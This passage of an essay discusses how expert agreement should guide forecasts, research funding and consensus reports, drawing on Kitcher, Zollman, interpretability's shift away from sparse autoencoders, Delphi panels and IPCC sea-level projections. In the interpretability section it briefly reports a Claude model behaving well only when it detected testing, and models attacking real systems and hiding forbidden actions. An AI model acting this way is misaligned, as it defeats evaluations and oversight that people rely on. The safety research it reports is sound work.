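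Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that "most" of the METR staff on the project judged the pace to have roughly doubled, which leaves open what the others thought.

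Trusting METR is still reasonable. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. But when an outside forecaster adopts METR's conclusion, her agreement reflects trust in METR rather than a second review of the evidence.

Forecasters can also count the same internal data twice, at different times. Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly after METR's report because people at AI companies had been warning that progress was accelerating, and he already believed them. A forecaster who shortened her timelines after those warnings, and then again after the report by as much as if she had never heard them, would be treating one company's data as two separate pieces of evidence.

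The November revisions therefore reflected both learning and shared dependence on one source. They also aren't a consensus among AI experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was still 2050 in the spring, although the panel used a different definition and answered before METR's report came out. If the institute repeats that question, the answers will show whether a much larger and more varied group finds the report as persuasive. A similar investigation at another leading company would be even more useful, because forecasters could compare its data with Anthropic's.

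## Should research effort follow what most experts agree on?

Experts can have good reasons to agree that one line of research is the most promising, and it can still be a mistake for everyone to work on it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two lines of work. If n people work on line A, it succeeds with probability

0.5n / (n + 20),

and if n people work on line B, it succeeds with probability

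0.3n / (n + 20).

The two lines of research, A and B, succeed or fail independently, and either one succeeding would solve the problem. With the same number of people working on it, A is more likely to succeed than B, so well-informed experts would all rank A first.

| People on A | People on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 42% | 0% | 42% |
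| 90 | 10 | 41% | 10% | 47% |
| 80 | 20 | 40% | 15% | 49% |
| 60 | 40 | 37.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 36% | 21% | 49% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 25% | 25% |

If a funder puts everyone on A because the experts prefer it, the chance of success is 42%, compared with 50% for a 60/40 split between A and B. The experts were right to prefer A, but the hundredth person on A raises its chance of success by only 0.07 percentage points, while the first person on B raises B's by 1.4. The exact split hardly matters, since putting anywhere from 50 to 80 people on A comes within about a percentage point of the best result, so the main mistake to avoid is leaving B with nobody.

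Splitting also protects the field if the experts have the ranking backwards. In that case, putting everyone on A gives a 25% chance of success, while the 60/40 split gives 48%. This is a large benefit in a field whose experts may share the same errors.

The benefit shrinks if the two lines tend to fail together. If B could succeed only when A did, the 60/40 split would give a 37.5% chance of success, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Two teams building different tools for reading a model's written reasoning are in roughly this position, because both tools fail if models stop writing down what they are doing.

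A ranking of research areas doesn't show how to divide money among them. Even the 2025 survey of research areas, which asked what extra money would achieve, produced a ranked list rather than a suggested division.

### The molecule that nobody solved

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the classic account of this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or guess and build toy models. Any one chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so all of them choose that method. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists are "still working on the problem".

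Kitcher's first mathematical version gives each method a success probability of

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the highest chance the method can reach, n is the number of people using it and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. To keep the algebra short, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

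Dividing the community is better than putting everyone on the more promising method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. With ceilings of p₁ = 50% and p₂ = 30%, N = 100 people and k = 0.05, the formula puts 55 people on the better method and 45 on the other. Dividing becomes more attractive as the community grows, as extra people help more quickly, or as the two methods get closer in promise.

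The chemists could all believe that the photographs are the better method while some of them build models anyway. Kitcher accepts this distinction between what chemists believe and what they work on, but doubts that it solves the problem by itself. A chemist who cares only about her own chance of finding the truth has no reason to pick the weaker method. A reason to pick it has to come from what everyone else is doing, and a survey of which line experts think is most promising doesn't cover that.

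Ambition can give some researchers a reason to work on the less promising line. Kitcher imagines selfish scientists who want a prize, and gives everyone who uses a successful method an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, so some people leave it. If the 100 researchers in the first example behaved this way, 68 would end up on A and 32 on B, even if they all agreed on which line was better. Their chance of at least one success would again be 50%.

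This only works if people on the less popular line of research can earn a living. If every funder pays only for the top-ranked work, a researcher who sees an opportunity in B has to give up her salary to pursue it. Kitcher's selfish scientists can also get stuck when a method needs many people before it produces anything, since one person switching alone achieves nothing. He suggests laboratory directors can help, because a director who changes her mind brings a whole team with her.

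Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move a continent, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea, which turned out to be right. People remember dissenters who were right more readily than the many who were wrong, so this example is weak evidence of how often dissenters succeed. But Kitcher's argument doesn't depend on their succeeding often. He also thinks it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, long after the evidence had turned against it. Having a handful of people work on a failing theory did chemistry little harm.

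### How fast communication can end a search

Researchers who start with different approaches may not keep them. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to study what happens when scientists learn from one another's results. Each simulated scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to her, then updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If the better method does badly at first by chance, everyone who hears about it may abandon it, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In some simulations, the community was more likely to settle on the better method when its members knew less about one another's results, though it took longer.

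Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) illustrates this with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients reported no bacteria in their stomachs, and researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

A simple calculation shows both the benefit and the drawback of keeping laboratories from sharing results. Suppose an old method works half the time, and three laboratories each try a new one on ten cases. Each laboratory drops the new method if it works in fewer than half of the cases that laboratory knows about. Either each laboratory sees only its own ten cases, or all three see the full thirty.

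| | Each laboratory decides alone | The laboratories pool their results |
|---|---|---|
| The new method really works 60% of the time, but all three drop it | 0.5% | 10% |
| The new method really works 40% of the time, but at least one keeps it | 75% | 18% |

The isolated laboratories almost never lose a good method, but they usually waste some effort on a bad one. Zollman (2010) warns against preserving too much variety. Limiting what scientists hear can preserve variety, and so can very strong initial opinions, but combining the two makes the variety "too stable" and the field fails to settle on anything.

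Later work showed that the case for less communication is narrow. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran this kind of simulation under a wider range of conditions. Zollman's effect appeared only when the problem was hard to learn about, meaning that there were few scientists, each collected little data, and the methods differed only slightly. Under other conditions, communicating less improved reliability little or not at all, and it slowed everyone down. They also argue that real communities can rarely tell which of these situations they are in.

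The benefit of keeping several approaches alive for a while has held up much better than Zollman's effect, in which groups that share fewer results can be more likely to reach the right answer. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024) links this benefit to many ways of improving group problem-solving, from individual stubbornness to sparse social networks. Parts of AI safety may well meet the narrow conditions for Zollman's effect, since few teams study some questions and it is hard to tell which of their methods works better. But a laboratory that kept a failed safety test to itself could leave others relying on a broken method. Funders can maintain variety with less risk by letting everyone read all the results and paying some people to continue with the less popular approach.

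### Did agreement mislead interpretability researchers?

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, is a real case to compare with these models. Much of the work aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The main difficulty was that single neurons, the units that make up a network, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

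Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one concept. Anthropic published promising results on a small model in October 2023, and other teams took up the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online overview of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse-engineering networks, using this and other methods.

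Those numbers show that the work was popular, but not that experts agreed it would succeed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out a serious weakness. When researchers replaced a model's activity at one layer with the sparse autoencoder's version of it, the model usually predicted text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the specialty didn't realise this. Leo Gao, who had worked on large sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thought the criticism seemed true but guessed that the tool could still be useful, and added that nobody knew how to judge its quality. Specialists knew about the problem while the work was still attracting money and people, and they disagreed about how much it mattered.

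#### Google DeepMind changes direction

The DeepMind team then tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly didn't. Attempts to remove unwanted knowledge from a model also went poorly. In March 2025 the team published its negative results and gave the method a lower priority.

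The public argument that year included several views. In April Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for much more interpretability research and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. In May Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called the attempt to reverse-engineer models misguided, arguing that years of effort had produced little of practical use and that the models might be too complex to reduce to simple mechanisms. Nanda took a position between them, writing that interpretability wouldn't reliably find deceptive AI by itself but was worth having as one safeguard among several.

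In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and seven colleagues announced a broader change, from pursuing complete reverse-engineering to working on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and testing their progress on practical tasks. One of their examples was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it had become good at detecting that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed that awareness by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the adjustment from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

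The DeepMind team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and argues that the next interpretability researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. They don't say the work is useless or should stop. A ranking can't settle where to add researchers. Someone could agree with the team and still think that complete reverse-engineering would be the most valuable achievement in the field.

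The team wants to judge ambitious work by how much it already helps with practical tasks, but a partial map of a network might be of little use until it is nearly complete. In that case, even work that was going to succeed would do badly on the tests until it was almost finished. The team concedes that it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

#### The cost of the mistake

The team blames its slow progress mainly on measurement. In 2024 it tracked how accurately sparse autoencoders could reproduce a model's activity with few active features, but it didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. It felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's results, it had learned little about whether the method could do what it had hoped. A team working alone could have made the same error, so this isn't strong evidence that agreement caused it. The method's popularity did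 make the error more consequential, because several teams put work into it before anyone had good evidence that it beat simpler methods.

The correction came about seventeen months after Anthropic's first results, which is fast by the standards of ulcer research. The team that had invested heavily ran the tests, published results that reflected badly on its own programme, and shifted its effort elsewhere. It didn't abandon sparse autoencoders entirely, because it still considers them good at finding things nobody thought to look for. This looks much more like a field correcting itself than one held back by consensus.

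Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says its team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

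Anthropic's move is not a second, independent verdict on reverse-engineering. Lindsey had discussed his approach with the DeepMind team for its 2025 post, and the two groups read each other's work. His reasons also concern what is urgent now, and would apply even if reverse-engineering had been going well.

The opposite worry is that, with two large teams moving the same way, too few people will be left working on the older approach. So far, that work has continued. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a "valuable tool". New methods are also appearing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another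 to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used this method in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

#### An assumption that may have been wrong

Agreement about superposition is more likely to have held the field back. Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were too jumbled to study directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. The neurons they selected steered models about as well as trained tools did. Those neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples.

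Nick Cammarata, who worked on the research that made superposition prominent, now makes a similar case in an essay summarised in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). He audited one open model and found that about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. He also found that sparse autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing neurons.

If he is right, many researchers spent years building tools to untangle neurons that mostly weren't tangled. As in the ulcer story, a reasonable early finding would have persuaded people to stop looking. But Cammarata also thinks some neurons looked messy because researchers had weaker tools and studied older kinds of network, so the assumption may have been fair when they adopted it. Africa describes the broader claim as a working hypothesis. A funder in 2023 couldn't have known the answer, but could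 have paid a few people to keep studying neurons. In the example with two lines of work, moving ten people to the less popular line captured more than half of the possible gain.

### Funding proposals that divide reviewers

Most funders have reviewers score each proposal and then support those with the highest averages, which puts controversial proposals at a disadvantage. Suppose five reviewers all give one proposal 7 out of 10, while a second gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, 7 to 6.4, even though two reviewers gave the second a perfect score.

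Some funders have tried rules that don't require reviewers to agree. In one programme, Denmark's Villum Foundation lets each reviewer pick one proposal to fund, even if the other reviewers object. ARPA-E, the American government's agency for high-risk energy research, lets its programme directors depart from the reviewers' scores. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea.

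This is good evidence that such rules are practical and change which projects get money. It is much weaker evidence that they produce more discoveries, because the directors knew things about the proposals that the scores didn't capture. A funder could test the rule itself by choosing at random, for each batch of proposals, whether to fund those with the best average scores or those with a strong supporter, and comparing the results years later.

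A rule that funds any proposal with a single top score would let in a lot of bad work. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of greatly overrating a bad proposal, there is a 65% chance that at least one reviewer on a panel of ten will do so. Villum's limit of one pick per reviewer encourages reviewers to be selective, since a reviewer who picks a weak proposal can't pick a better one. She could still pick a friend's proposal, so the funder has to check for conflicts of interest.

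In AI safety, a rule like this could help verifiable architectures, the area that divided raters most in the 2025 survey. That disagreement is a reason to look at why the supporters are enthusiastic, and perhaps to pay for a small first test that could change the sceptics' minds. It isn't enough on its own to justify funding the area, because reviewers also disagree about bad ideas.

### When everyone should work on the same thing

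The argument for dividing effort assumes that the field is large enough. With the two formulas from the first example, a field of nine or fewer researchers does best if they all work on A, because A still has so few people that moving anyone to B would lose more than it gained.

A deadline can put a large field in the same position. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. If researchers have only a tenth of the time they expected, 100 people can do only what ten would have done, and the chance of success is about 17% whether they all work on A or one of them works on B. A funder then loses almost nothing by funding only A.

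Kitcher reaches a similar result for a choice between two rival theories. Suppose experts give the theories probabilities q₁ and q₂ that add up to 1. Working on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, and working on the false one loses the same amount. Dividing the field gives a probability p of finding out which is true, and that later answer is worth u₂. Dividing is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

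If experts are split 60/40 and p is 50%, dividing research effort is better if the later answer is worth more than 40% of the early one. If they are split 90/10, the later answer would have to be worth 1.6 times as much as the early one, so the field should concentrate its effort. Strong agreement and an urgent deadline both favour following the majority, provided the agreement reflects real evidence rather than a shared mistake.

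But a deadline can also change which line of research is best. A might have the higher chance of eventual success but be unlikely to produce anything by 2027. Experts who ranked A first without a date in mind haven't said which line to concentrate on before then. Both interpretability teams considered time when they changed direction. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values results in the next two to five. Lindsey's horizon is shorter still.

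Some research also needs many people or a great deal of computing power before it yields anything. Suppose that two lines of research, A and B, each need 60 people, and that A then has a 50% chance of success and B a 30% chance. With 100 people, an even split achieves nothing, so at least 60 should work on A. With 120, the field can staff both, which raises the chance of at least one success to 65%. Similarly, if a safety method can only be tested by training a very large model with it, ten teams that each have a tenth of the necessary computers will learn nothing unless they choose one method and pool their computers. Much of AI safety isn't like this, since a few people can often test an idea on a small or openly available model.

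Variety in research approaches also does harm if it continues after the evidence clearly favours one of them. Wu and O'Connor, in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, point out that a field is worse off when it fails to agree quickly on a theory that works. In AI safety, such a delay could harm the public. If one way of monitoring AI models clearly catches more dangerous behaviour than the others, every company should adopt it for the models it releases, even while a few researchers keep working on the alternatives.

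## How should a panel or statement report what experts believe?

A funder who reads that most experts favour one way of monitoring AI models usually can't check the claim herself. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that someone in her position should ask what best explains the agreement. If the best explanation is that the experts know something, their agreement is good evidence. But they may have been lucky, been misled by a shared bias, or decided to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

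The last of these happened in 1956, according to the philosopher John Beatty, whose work Miller draws on. Leading geneticists wrote a consensus report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences and hid major disagreements about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller names three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

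- The experts share enough terms and standards of evidence to be agreeing on the same thing. A 1994 United Nations conference on population arguably failed this test, because its members agreed on a text while understanding phrases like "reproductive rights" differently.
- Several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The experts are socially diverse. If every study clearing passive smoking had tobacco money behind it, a reader should distrust the result, however varied the studies looked.

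Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, thought it was enough for a group to be large, uncoerced and without a shared interest or bias. Miller replies with the stomach-ulcer case, which Zollman also used. Doctors dismissed the bacterial theory for several unrelated reasons: a prominent scientist had rejected it, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. Different pressures can lead different people to the same mistake, so the lack of a shared interest or bias isn't enough.

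Jacob Stegenga disputes the third condition, diversity. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks a consensus process should include all the available evidence, judge it by several criteria, and limit how freely people can interpret it. Diversity helps with the first two, but Stegenga thinks rigorous methods can be enough without it. That is plausible for a drug with twenty clinical trials, but less so for AI risk, where researchers have no agreed method for weighing a laboratory test against an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

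Perfect agreement is also a reason to ask how a panel reached it. Suppose that each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a well-supported claim. The chance that more than 90 of them accept it is about 97%, but the chance that all 100 do is less than 1%. Unanimity in a group that size suggests that the members influenced each other or that someone kept quiet about disagreeing.

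### Miller's conditions and one AI risk

The 2025 Delphi panel's average estimate was a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A weaker claim is that the chance is at least 10%.

The panel did poorly at establishing shared terms. Panelists used "catastrophe" for very different events, and the category itself covers deliberate misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, and accidents. In Saeri and colleagues' description of their severity scale, "severe" financial losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose.

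The survey collected ratings and optional comments but didn't ask experts which evidence they relied on, so it is unclear whether different kinds of evidence support the claim. Tests of what models can do, records of attacks that used AI, and forecasters' past accuracy might all support it. Superforecasters' much lower estimates of the probability of extinction are about a different question, but anyone who thinks all the evidence is consistent would have to explain them.

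The panel was moderately diverse, but few members came from the leading AI developers, and worried people may have been more willing to volunteer. The funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the results, and it has no obvious interest in high estimates.

By Miller's test, the panel's average is weak evidence that the chance is above 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The chance may still be above 10%. A follow-up could test this better by splitting the category into misuse, wrong goals and accidents, and by asking experts what kind of evidence they based each estimate on.

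### Why few experts file a dissent

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held conferences where experts tried to settle disputed medical questions, and these produced more than 160 reports. The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks the conferences added little knowledge. She argues that they could help only when there was enough evidence to answer a question but doctors hadn't yet recognised what it showed. In her view, the NIH usually held them either before there was enough evidence or after the answer was already clear to doctors.

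Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such meetings can answer practical questions that researchers don't normally ask, and explain the reasoning behind the answers. Both points apply to AI safety. A conference can help a regulator decide what to require from companies before anyone is sure whether a monitoring method works, though it can't settle that question.

The NIH allowed its panels to issue minority reports, but they issued only three, according to Dang's *Minority Reports* (2023). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also allows them for its summaries. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022), a study of how the IPCC reaches agreement, finds that members rarely use the option. This shortage of dissents is poor evidence that the experts agreed, though they may have, because an expert who writes a dissent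 has to do extra work and annoy her colleagues. Beatty points out in *Consensus* that consensus at the IPCC means that nobody openly objects, so it is unclear how far the members agree.

Dang wants groups that can't agree to publish a majority and a minority report, both signed. Without that option, a scientist who rejects her co-authors' conclusion can only take her name off the paper. A minority report would have been useful to any of the 2025 Delphi study's 188 authors who disliked its policy recommendations. In one large psychology project, 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions and promised in advance to publish any substantial dissent. Nobody needed to write one, because the main paper could describe the remaining disagreements. The organisers thought the promise had made people more confident about joining. The project shows that sceptics and supporters can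 work together without deciding beforehand to agree, though one project can't show that dissents will always be rare.

Beatty and Alfred Moore propose a different target for consensus. A discussion needs people who truly hold the minority view, and they may never give it up. The whole group can still agree that the discussion was adequate, and in that sense let the majority's view stand for the group. Miller doubts that this will be easy. A Delphi facilitator could at least measure this agreement by asking everyone, in the last round, whether the feedback had presented their best argument fairly. When 30 of 100 experts reject the majority view, readers can trust the process much more if 27 of the 30 say they had a fair hearing than if only 5 do.

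### How a climate report lost its worst case

In 2007 the IPCC's summary for policymakers projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers outside the polar regions, and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start flowing into the sea much faster. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

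In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the drive for agreement had drawn attention to the expected outcome and away from more extreme ones. They note, in an extract published by Grist, that the IPCC's new range for sea level rise was narrower than the one in its previous report and had a lower upper limit. The range had narrowed even though scientists had recently seen ice sheets behave in ways their models couldn't reproduce, which showed that they understood the ice less well than they had thought.

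A consensus statement can leave out what readers most need to know even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose five experts think the sea could rise by at most 60, 70, 80, 150 and 200 centimetres. All of them accept the sentence "the sea could rise by 60 centimetres", so it stays in through every round of editing. An engineer designing a sea wall would much rather know that two of the five think 150 is possible.

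IPCC scientists replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the criticism was misleading, and pointed to passages in the summary acknowledging that the ice sheets might contribute more. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that a qualification in words doesn't make up for what the numbers in a prominent table leave out. Another part of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) did warn that the ice sheets could contribute 4 to 6 metres or more over centuries to millennia. So the IPCC hadn't concealed the danger, but its critics were right that a busy official would probably remember "59 centimetres". The IPCC could also have asked specialists individually for their estimates and published the spread.

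O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed people involved for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). They concluded that the IPCC's writers had become less certain about West Antarctica partly because of new findings, but also because of how the IPCC chose them and how they worked together in their writing groups. With different writers, the report might have included a projection.

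In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued that this was part of a wider pattern, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They thought climate scientists tended to underestimate coming changes because scientists value restraint and don't want to seem alarmist. Oppenheimer co-wrote this paper and both earlier critiques, and Naomi Oreskes co-wrote two of the three, so the three papers aren't independent. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) separately warned that excessive caution about ice sheets could lock in future disasters.

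The IPCC has since changed its practice. In its 2013 report, it included faster ice flow in the main range. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely range and separately warned that it couldn't rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. Researchers still disagree about such extremes, and SciTechDaily reports that a later study found one of the worst ice-sheet projections highly unlikely. That supports publishing worst cases, since other scientists could test this one only because somebody had published it.

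### Formats that record disagreement

Murray Turoff designed the Policy Delphi, which has a chapter in Linstone and Turoff's handbook, to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy. Participants rate how desirable and feasible each proposal is, and how important and sound the arguments for it are. The scales have no neutral point, though participants can decline to judge. The facilitator then looks for the source of each disagreement.

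Suppose a panel rates a proposal to make companies test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. A single score for support might average 3 out of 5. Separate ratings for desirability and feasibility might show that 90% of the experts think testing is desirable, but half think nobody can yet do it reliably. That disagreement is about a fact, so a funder can pay for research on it.

A Policy Delphi still needs a rule for when to stop. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, who showed the transport planners a false chart, suggested stopping when answers are stable instead of when they agree. If n₁ₖ and n₂ₖ are the numbers of experts who chose answer k in two successive rounds, and N is the number of experts, then the change between rounds is

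Σ|n₂ₖ − n₁ₖ| / 2N.

"Experiments in Delphi Methodology" treated a panel's answers as stable when their distribution changed by less than 15% between rounds. For example, 20 experts might rate a risk from 1 to 5, with eight choosing 1, two choosing 2, two choosing 4 and eight choosing 5. In the next round, one expert moves from 2 to 3. That is one expert in 20, a 5% change, so the facilitator stops and reports two opposed camps. A facilitator who waited for agreement would keep sending questionnaires until one camp gave in or left.

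The measure shows no change if four experts at each end swap sides. Answers may also be stable because people are bored. A facilitator who fixed the number of rounds beforehand can still use the measure to report whether opinions had settled by the end.

According to *Uncertainty* (2022), the IPCC's confidence scale takes account of both the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. An AI safety panel could report the two separately. Readers who saw "high agreement, little evidence" would then know that many people share the view but few have tested it.

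### What to publish

The failures described so far suggest six things that organisers of a Delphi study should publish.

| What to publish | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| How many people the organisers invited, and how many declined or didn't reply | Readers mistake a like-minded group for the whole field |
| The consensus threshold and number of rounds, before the first answers arrive | Organisers can choose whichever rule produces agreement |
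| The first-round answers | Nobody can see how far experts disagreed before they learned the group's view |
| How many experts moved between rounds, and from which answer to which | Following the majority looks the same as learning |
| The last answers of people who left | Agreement rises because dissenters quit |
| The full distribution of final answers | An average hides opposed camps and worst-case estimates |

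The choice of threshold matters because measures of agreement respond very differently to the same changes in a panel. Birko, Dove and Özdemir, in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated panels whose members started with random ratings from 1 to 10 and then moved towards the nearest cluster of opinion. Varying the members' willingness to conform from none to complete changed the share of pairs who agreed by 48 percentage points, but changed the interquartile range by only 8% of the scale's length. Varying the size of the panel from 6 to 50 members changed the interquartile range by 40% of the scale's length and the share of agreeing pairs by less than two points. An organiser who picks a measure after seeing the answers can therefore often find one that shows a consensus.

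A panel that polls its experts in more than one round should report how many changed their answers in each direction, as well as the net change. If support for a claim rises from 60 to 70 experts out of 100, 10 people may have joined the majority while nobody left it. Or 30 may have joined and 20 left, which would suggest that half the panel was unsure. The panel should also report whether the experts who changed their answers gave a reason.

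Experts who drop out of a study can change its result substantially. Suppose 272 experts answer a question in the first round, 214 finish the study, as in 2025, and 92% of those 214 agree at the end. Agreement among all 272 would be 72% if everyone who left disagreed and 94% if they all agreed. Including their last answers can replace that range with a single number.

These rules take little work to follow, but publishing how each person's rating changed could identify people on a small panel. With only five raters, an organiser might have to report only how many ratings went up, went down or stayed the same. She should also publish the number of people who declined, but not their names, since some will have declined because they were busy.

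Most of the table doesn't apply to a joint statement, which has no rounds. Its organisers can still report how many people they asked, split the text into separate claims, and let each signer mark the ones they accept. An official would then see how many signers want to halt the work and how many only think that AI could be very dangerous. The statement would look less impressive, and some organisers may decide that the extra detail isn't worth the lost attention. In that case, they shouldn't present the list of signers as a measure of what experts think should happen.

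### An experiment for an AI risk panel

Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi's written reasons and repeated rounds help to distinguish stable consensus from premature convergence. For AI risk, nobody seems to have run the experiment that would test this. It would go as follows:

1. About 270 AI experts answer the same twenty questions alone. Ten will have answers within a year, such as whether a model will pass a certain test of hacking skill, and ten are about long-term risks.
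2. The facilitator randomly divides the experts into three equal groups. One group sees nothing, one sees the median and the interquartile range, and one sees written reasons without any numbers. The statistics and reasons come from all 270 experts, so that the groups don't differ because one happened to start with an odd median.
3. Everyone answers again.
4. A year later, the facilitator scores both rounds of answers to the ten short-term questions.

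The first group shows how much people change their answers just by thinking again. If the second group's answers narrow much more than the first group's without becoming more accurate, the extra convergence is artificial. If the third group's answers become more accurate and stay spread out, future panels should circulate reasons without statistics. The long-term questions can't show who is right, but they can show whether experts move just as far toward the median when nobody will ever check their answers.

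Ninety people per group is enough to find a large effect. If 20% of experts would change a given answer without feedback and 40% would after seeing statistics, the experiment would detect the difference about 85% of the time. If the second figure were 30%, it would detect the difference only about a third of the time, although combining many questions would help. One brilliant comment could also make the third group do better than people shown reasons usually would. The facilitator could avoid this by showing each expert a different random selection of reasons.

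An organiser who already plans a Delphi study of this size would only need to send three versions of the second questionnaire. She couldn't report a single headline consensus, because two-thirds of the panel wouldn't see the usual statistics, but she could still report everyone's first-round answers.

### When dissent is for sale

Publishing more disagreement could help people who want to delay action. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how politically motivated people outside climate science created a controversy about it. People with money and an interest in delay can demand ever more scrutiny, however strong the evidence is, and a minority report would give them something official to quote. Dang also cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy.

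She proposes that dissenters sign their reports, so that readers can look up who pays them. This helps only if the group is honest, and she concedes that minority reports may not suit a field that special interests have already captured. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that dissent is harmful if it meets four conditions: wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it puts producers' interests above the public's safety, and the people who would profit aren't the ones in danger. Much tobacco research would meet all four. The condition about standards is hard to apply in AI safety, because the field has few established ones.

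Reporting how many experts disagree protects a panel from lobbyists better than leaving the disagreement out. If 97 of 100 experts accept a claim and the report gives that figure, it is easy to refute a lobbyist who says the experts are divided. But if the report claims unanimity, the lobbyist can show it is wrong as soon as one of the other three speaks up. Some voters will still lose interest when they hear about the three, however the figure is reported. But experts who hide a real disagreement also mislead the officials who rely on them, and lose those officials' trust if it comes out.

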